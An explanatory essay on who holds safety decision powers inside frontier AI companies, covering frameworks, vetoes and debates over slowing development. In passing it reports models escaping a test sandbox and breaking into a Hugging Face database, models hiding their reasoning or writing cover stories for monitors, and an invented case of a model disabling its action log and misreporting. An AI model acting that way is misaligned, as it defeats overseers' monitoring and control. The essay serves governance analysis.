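# Safety staff and executives inside AI companies: who enforces the limits on powerful systems

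## Who decides inside an AI company whether a model is safe enough?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems decide largely for themselves whether a new system is safe enough. Outsiders know most about how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, make this decision, and less about how Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do. These systems are called frontier models, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. Several people inside each company take part in the decision, from the researcher who runs a test to the directors who can dismiss the chief executive.

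### The people

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and build the safeguards meant to contain both. They usually learn of a problem first and understand it best. They tend to want more time, because a strange test result may take weeks to explain and launch schedules rarely allow for that.

A head of safety sits above them and turns their findings into advice that an executive can act on. Titles vary; at OpenAI, Saachi Jain is head of safety systems. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which she explained why one model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want of it). OpenAI also advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job would involve developing threat models (accounts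 of how a given harm could come about), testing for dangerous capabilities and helping to set risk thresholds. Such posts don't always last. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its safety policy.

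Research leaders run the training of new models. They know how a model was developed and what it would take to redo the work, and they want results. They may also manage the safety staff. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a July 2026 piece by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint, described a reorganisation at OpenAI that put the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. Safety staff who work inside research see a model earlier, but their manager also has to keep the research moving.

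The chief executive knows the finances, the customers and what rivals are about to do, but learns about a model's faults mostly from summaries. Chief executives don't necessarily care only about growth, but Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Its members meet periodically and rely on what managers tell them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the board is responsible for a public mission as well as the business. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees help choose the company's board. The trustees have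 no financial stake in Anthropic and the least to gain from a launch, but they are also the furthest from the test results.

### Three decisions: training, internal use, release

"Is it safe enough?" is really three questions, and a company can answer yes to one and no to another.

A company first decides whether to train a model, or to continue training it. This decision seemed to be about cost when a half-trained model sat idle on a server, but a model can now do damage during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, and many of those tasks now involve running code and using software tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety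 case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments, and OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI.

The next decision concerns internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, whether or not the public can use it. This is a separate decision because the versions that staff work with may lack the safeguards of the public product, and because the models increasingly help to build their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The article also describes the clearest case of harm so far. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models without their usual guardrails, one of them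 unreleased, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and also hosted the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

Public release brings other dangers because millions of strangers can try to misuse the model, and Schuett notes how difficult it is to keep a deployed model from causing harm. The three decisions therefore call for different evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs research with containment, internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and release with protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon might pass the tests for release and still be unfit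 to run unattended on the company's own servers.

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on the worries of staff at both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her article, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the debate had spread from whether to release the strongest models to whether to keep future ones for internal use only, and then to whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe.

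### Safety frameworks

The written basis for these decisions is the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The basic commitment is that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before it goes further. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

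Companies began publishing such policies in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September, and OpenAI followed in December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic still describes its RSP as voluntary, but the law now regulates this area in part. In 2026 OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of a Californian statute and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

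A framework also has to assign the decisions to somebody, and this part is often drafted less well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores how companies set up their decision-making. One company got 90% for its risk committee, which includes its chief responsible AI officer and its general counsel, and 75% for its rules on when to proceed, but zero on whether it names a person accountable for each risk.

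### Four kinds of power

People can hold quite different powers over a decision, and words like "oversight" and "review" tend to blur them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of internal safety leaders. It recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive must both approve decisions that rest on the company's risk assessments.

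OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include a veto for individual senior managers, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a run, and any one of them should be able to refuse it, even if all the others approve.

Some rules combine approval and veto, but the two differ when the person holding the power says nothing. A launch that needs the head of safety's approval can't go ahead until she gives it. If she has only a veto, the launch goes ahead unless she objects under her own name, against colleagues who have worked on it for months.

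The power to stop something already running is harder to use than any of these. Work continues unless somebody interrupts it, each hour of interruption costs money, and the person who sees the problem may be a junior engineer on a night shift. A company can make this easier by deciding beforehand when to pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI set such a rule for its monitoring system in August 2026. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Because nobody has to prove the danger first, pausing takes much less courage.

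The same person may have different powers over different decisions. A head of safety might approve releases, advise on training, and have no say over which staff use a model internally. Outsiders can also read the same arrangement as either oversight or a right of approval. OpenAI writes in its framework that the SSC "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions, while the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the committee as supposedly having an effective right of approval over the company's actions, up to halting a release.

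### Delegation, and what the boss can't see

An AI company's board delegates the running of the company to the chief executive, who delegates safety to an officer, who delegates the tests to staff. Staff then report their results back up the same chain. Economists describe each link as a principal-agent problem. The principal hands a task to an agent, cannot fully see what the agent does or knows, and has to allow for the agent wanting something slightly different. Information is lost at each link, and the losses add up. Hundreds of pages of test logs become a ten-page memo for the safety officer, then a paragraph for the chief executive, then perhaps a line in the board's papers.

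*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), is the standard account of how this affects power. It distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often lies with whoever holds the information.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate studies the possible projects and recommends one to his superior, who can always overrule him. If she has studied the projects herself, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, she does better to accept his recommendation than to choose blindly, as long as their interests overlap to some degree, so he effectively makes the decision. Anything that keeps her from studying the projects, such as having too many subordinates or too little time, gives him more control. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside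 members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they waited for the finished document before getting involved. The model also shows why a subordinate may withhold bad news. When his aims differ enough from his superior's, he may tell her less because he fears what she will do once she knows. When their aims are close, her authority can instead encourage him to speak.

The theory fits AI companies with one difference. In the model, no project goes ahead if the superior knows nothing about it and is told nothing. At a company with a launch date, the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it. Executives' ignorance therefore helps whoever is proposing the launch, usually the research and product side, and safety staff have to get information to executives even to delay it.

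AI companies ask safety staff to check decisions made by the people who hire them, set their pay and can dismiss them. This reverses ordinary delegation, in which the superior checks the subordinate. Compliance officers in banks are in the same position, and large firms conventionally address the problem with the Three Lines Model, which Schuett sets out. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Most safety teams look like a second line. Schuett wants frontier developers to add the third, so that directors get an account of the risks that doesn't come from the executives. He concedes that senior management can capture internal auditors too. Anthropic has one small route of this kind to the board. When an employee's complaint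 about a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member.

### An invented case: one week to launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model next Thursday. Today a safety researcher finishes testing it on 400 simulated office jobs. In six, the model turned off the log of its actions and then reported that everything had gone normally. She finds this alarming. The head of the training team points out that four of the six jobs contained an oddly worded instruction, which might explain the behaviour. Either could be right, and finding out would take two weeks. The chief executive has an hour to discuss it on Monday, a competitor is launching this month, and the board next meets in three weeks.

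If a head of safety who wants a two-week delay can only advise, the chief executive can read her memo and still launch on schedule without breaking any rule. If the launch needs her approval, the training team has to persuade her or accept the delay. If she has a veto, she can force the same delay, but the launch goes ahead unless she actively refuses.

Meanwhile, 3,000 employees have been using the model since last month, some of them to write the software that records what models do. Nobody has raised this because the argument is about Thursday's release. Postponing the release would not stop employees from using the model, and only someone with authority over internal use could do that today.

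The chief executive has the formal authority to launch a model, but the head of safety can influence that decision through the wording of her memo. Suppose she writes that the model concealed its actions in 1.5% of runs. The chief executive, who has not seen the logs, will probably hesitate. If she instead writes that testers saw rare logging anomalies, most of them under unusual instructions, and are looking into them, the chief executive will probably launch, even though both statements are accurate.

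## On what do safety staff and executives agree, and where do they part?

The chief executive and the head of safety in that invented case were arguing over a matter of two weeks. By late 2026, their real counterparts agreed in public on the much larger point that AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe, and that the companies should slow down. They agreed far less about what slowing down involves and who should go first.

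### The common ground

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories start from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and they admit that the resulting speedup is hard to predict, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They want the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace. They don't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so someone who thinks the present speed is fine could still support the letter.

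The programmer and blogger Willison counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Other senior executives signed too (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The letter is therefore good evidence of how widely people in these companies share the worry, but poor evidence of a staff revolt. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may dislike publicity, but others may have doubted that their employer would welcome their signature.

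In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was persuaded because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of models more capable but no better aligned than OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

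He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside them with access much like an employee's. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the other two to negotiation.

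Altman backed the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded assessors, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He had already written in August that OpenAI would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), though OpenAI's leadership would judge when that had happened.

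To make the judgement less discretionary, Pachocki (2026) proposed in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average, over the passage, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and at about 0.76 the company's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model scoring 0.76 is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between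 two equally likely tokens.

The measure is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to predict the next danger. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

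He hasn't said exactly what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would check, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes perplexity scores hard to compare. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage where it learns to predict text, so it may miss much of what the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

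### What employees told Axios

Many employees see the trouble at that later stage. The news site Axios published Mills's investigation on 24 November 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay. Her sources described two problems with the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The more capable a model is, the better it gets at cheating to collect rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. Researchers normally look for such cheating in the model's written reasoning. But the most advanced models had hidden that reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), which summarises the investigation. Each problem makes the other worse, because training encourages cheating while the best way to notice it stops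 working.

One researcher told Mills that if companies keep going until models are smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Mills's sources are unnamed, and two dozen people can't show how common a view is among the thousands who work at the two companies. Frightened people are probably also more likely to talk to reporters. Outsiders can't examine unreleased models to check what the sources say about them. But Pachocki had just expressed much the same worry, more calmly and under his own name, when he wrote that he expects current methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate and models to become more aware of being tested.

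OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. In the replies these outlets published, neither company disputed the sources' description of the models.

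Rank is a poor guide to people's views. Some of Mills's sources think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to end. Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, is asking for a limit on his own work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed his chief executive's essay on the day it appeared and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

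### Slow down, or stop training?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls halting or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks which of these reasons would still hold if everybody paused. The worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear, because they would have paused too. The benefits would come later. The remaining reason is Amodei's belief that safe development is possible, and thezvi complains that he explains neither why he believes this nor why Anthropic would notice if it were false. The second complaint seems to me more serious. A promise to stop on discovering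 a danger is of little use if the models can hide the danger, and people in Amodei's industry increasingly think they can.

Much also depends on what researchers could learn in the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who wants to stop training can accept all of this, since researchers could study the existing models just as well if no new ones were being trained. But they would learn nothing about faults that appear only in stronger models, which is probably the best technical argument for continuing slowly.

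Pachocki's proposal falls between the two camps, fitting neither neatly. Companies could train freely below his limit but not above it until the monitoring milestone was met. His slowdown would become a permanent stop to training above the limit if nobody ever found a successor to today's monitors.

### Release a model, or keep it inside?

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Anthropic already has such a model. In August it disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions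 it trains as part of ordinary research.

Keeping a model in-house protects against misuse by outsiders but does nothing about Amodei's first worry, AI that builds better AI. It may even make that worry worse, because a company that reserves its best model for its own researchers is using it to build better AI. Business Today describes a middle course, in which companies could let customers use the strongest models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications.

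Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An executive might take this as a reason to release the model, since hiding it achieves so little, while an employee who wants training to stop might conclude that the company should never have made it.

### Act alone, or only with rivals?

The executives' best argument is that if a careful company stops training, its rivals will continue and win its customers. Stopping would delay the danger only slightly, and the strongest model in the world would soon belong to a firm with weaker safeguards. Amodei adds that a successful company can improve the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices.

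Some evidence suggests that rivals do step in. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But that deal was for existing models. A company that paused training would lose its lead more gradually and could watch what its rivals did in the meantime.

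The dissenters' best reply is that every company can use the same argument. Each believes its rivals are less careful, so each continues, and together they create the race that each cites as its reason. Thezvi accuses Anthropic of contributing to this, since its progress pushes others to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and he grants in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A lead is also worth having only if the leader can control what it has built, and if the researcher who spoke to Mills is right, even a careful company's model would trick its makers.

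This reply weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what, but it doesn't show that other companies would stop if one did. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to admit embedded assessors, which suggests that one company's example can spread. But hosting a few assessors costs much less than leaving a training run idle, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause.

When governments won't arrange a joint slowdown, an executive who will slow down only if everyone does has in practice decided to carry on. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

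### How much evidence is enough?

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He therefore knew in detail what evidence OpenAI considered sufficient, and he thought it was inadequate.

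Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Redundancy means having several safeguards against the same failure, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He argued that OpenAI and its competitors have far less of it, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown.

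One difficulty with the comparison is that nuclear power and aviation went through trial and error themselves. They learned much of their caution from accidents that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* observes. Robinson's best defence is the word "irreversible", because nobody can apply the lessons of an accident that can't be undone. Redundancy is also harder to build into AI. An engineer can add a second cooling pump that fails independently of the first, but a model that has learned to deceive one monitor may well deceive the next.

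According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wants companies to draw on the safety expertise of other industries. He also wants a new science that can ensure models "make safe choices when we aren't looking", and wants it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. More of the current tests wouldn't satisfy him, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

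The companies also apply different standards from one another. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. That same month Anthropic concluded that its most capable models required no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI considered whether it could rule out a danger, while Anthropic considered whether its precautions were adequate. Both decisions may have been right, since the models were different, but a company that checks only its precautions can proceed despite a danger it couldn't have ruled out.

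### Do executives grasp the risk?

Several of Mills's sources felt that some top executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, according to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). Some employees also feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK notes that the investigation includes no specific response from executives to this charge. The two accusations differ, because an executive who puts profit first may fully understand the risks.

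Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately", and Hubinger agreed, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), another researcher said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

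Each account could be true of some executives, and the remedy depends on which is more common. Better briefings would help an executive who doesn't understand the risk, but would do little for one who already worries about it and believes that a rival would take the company's place. That executive might even welcome a rule that bound every company.

Robinson offers a third explanation, temperament. He wrote that the moment calls for a humility "that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". Such people can fully accept the same test results as their safety staff and still expect to solve the problem in time. Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought to change this way of thinking, but that the speed of work at OpenAI made it nearly impossible.

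## What powers do the companies' written rules give to each of them?

A head of safety who thinks a launch is a mistake can do only what her company's rules allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their rules. OpenAI's allow one person to approve a release against the advice of the internal safety group, while Anthropic's require two people to agree, including the officer who runs the safety policy.

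### OpenAI: advice before a release

OpenAI's release procedure is set out in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), mostly in Appendix B. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace it. The newer framework refers readers to Appendix B for the details of who governs deployment, and when OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

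The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy the law, has a lower threshold that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the second document but not a severe one under the first, though the same people would decide what to do about it.

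Before a release, staff run a set of automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that is treated as a sign the model may have reached a danger threshold. The staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability.

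If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report sets out each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or conclude that they are inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

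The SAG decides a few things itself. It approves the threat models and makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. The second power matters because a system outside the framework never needs a Safeguards Report.

The SAG's recommendations on safeguards and release go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. That person decides whether to launch and accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who keeps recommending delay could therefore lose the seat at the end of the year if leadership doesn't renew the term.

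OpenAI's rules also let leadership decide on a launch without the SAG's participation. The SAG therefore can't delay a launch by saying nothing, and it has neither a right of approval nor a veto.

Letting OpenAI's leadership go ahead without a recommendation from the SAG has some advantages. A single named decision-maker can't blame a committee, and a committee that could block a launch by not meeting might do so for bad reasons. But the rule takes away much more of the SAG's power than is needed to prevent delays. OpenAI could have given the SAG a deadline instead, and it already has a fast track for urgent reviews when a danger develops quickly.

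OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who rejects the SAG's advice therefore has to expect that staff will find out. Above the chief executive, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

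The rules for internal use have more gaps. The Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model that reaches the High threshold for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will evade the people and systems overseeing it.

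The framework is strictest about models that reach the Critical threshold, but the chain of decisions is also hardest to follow there. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Help Net Security reports that some of Astra's training and testing met the company's new security standards, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

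Whether that satisfied the instruction to halt depends on two questions. The first is whether a model counts as having reached the threshold when OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it has. OpenAI had written in May that it sometimes treated such models as having crossed a threshold. The second is whether the new security standards were the safeguards that OpenAI had said it still needed to specify. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee had the final say on both.

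By November, OpenAI had added a mandatory safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to the public. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so as worded, the SAG's part in these reviews is optional.

### OpenAI: a veto over training

OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, give safety staff much more power, because each senior manager who reviews a training run's safety case should have a veto. According to thezvi's summary, these managers are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine before a project starts that it has failed and explain why.

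Two of these three managers come from the research side. They could always outvote the head of safety under majority rule, but they can't override a veto.

The Chinese news site DoNews reports that the managers in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. The aim is for training teams to push for safety work themselves. This could matter more than the veto, which a head of safety can use only rarely if she doesn't want colleagues to start working around her. It could also tempt managers to describe a serious incident as a minor one, since a serious one would hurt their reviews.

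A head of safety with a veto needs reliable evidence to know when to use it, and other recommendations protect that evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two of them. One is to store records of what models did where nobody can later edit them. The other is to limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the company blocks it from going further.

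Thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. More vetoes would also block more sound runs. If each person with a veto wrongly blocks one sound run in twenty, independently of the others, three such people would block about 14% of sound runs and ten would block about 40%. Extra reviewers catch more dangers if they tend to miss different things. If each would miss a particular danger half the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it one time in eight. Three senior managers who have read the same safety case will tend to miss the same things, so another such manager would add little. An engineer who has watched the run itself might add a good deal, which is the best argument for thezvi's proposal.

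The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express. They are also not yet formal rules. OpenAI writes that it is "working on a framework to codify these practices", though DoNews reports that the company has begun to put them into effect.

The head of safety would therefore have the most formal power during training and less at release, where she can advise but not veto. OpenAI says that during training it is less certain of a model's alignment and has to rely more on containment and monitoring, which is a reason to be strict early on. But millions of people will use the released model, and a fault that testers find in the last week before launch may never have shown up in training.

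### Anthropic: two signatures

Anthropic organises its decisions around a Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in effect since 8 July 2026, it publishes one every three to six months, rather than with each new model. The report covers every model available to the public. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by sabotaging important work or by automating research. The report automatically covers any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

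Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the draft and the criticism, and together make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

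That last step partly solves the problem of directors seeing only a summary of a summary, because they get the internal feedback along with the decision. But they get it after the decision is made, so by the time a trustee reads the critics and finds them convincing, the model may already be in use.

The RSO has six listed duties:

1. proposing updates to the policy when needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments;
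3. checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
5. receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
6. making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of the second duty. A Risk Report needs approval from both the RSO and the chief executive, so the RSO can hold up a plan by not signing, and the chief executive can't sign on the RSO's behalf. Anthropic sets out no way to break a deadlock between them, so the more cautious outcome applies and the plan stays on hold.

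The duty to secure resources may prevent more trouble than the more dramatic powers. If nobody hired the people to build a monitoring system in March, an officer who finds out in June can only delay the launch or let it go ahead without the system.

The RSO's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't specify in the policy who appoints or can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, the second signature is a weaker check than it appears. The RSO also applies the rules, interprets them and can propose changes to them. A small company in a fast-moving field may need one person with all these powers, since no policy can anticipate every later product. Still, an officer under pressure to approve a launch could find it easier to interpret a clause loosely than to refuse.

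Some decisions will fall between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish one, and staff could be using the model throughout that time. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy any such model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. These steps all come after the decision, so the RSO's approval is the main check beforehand.

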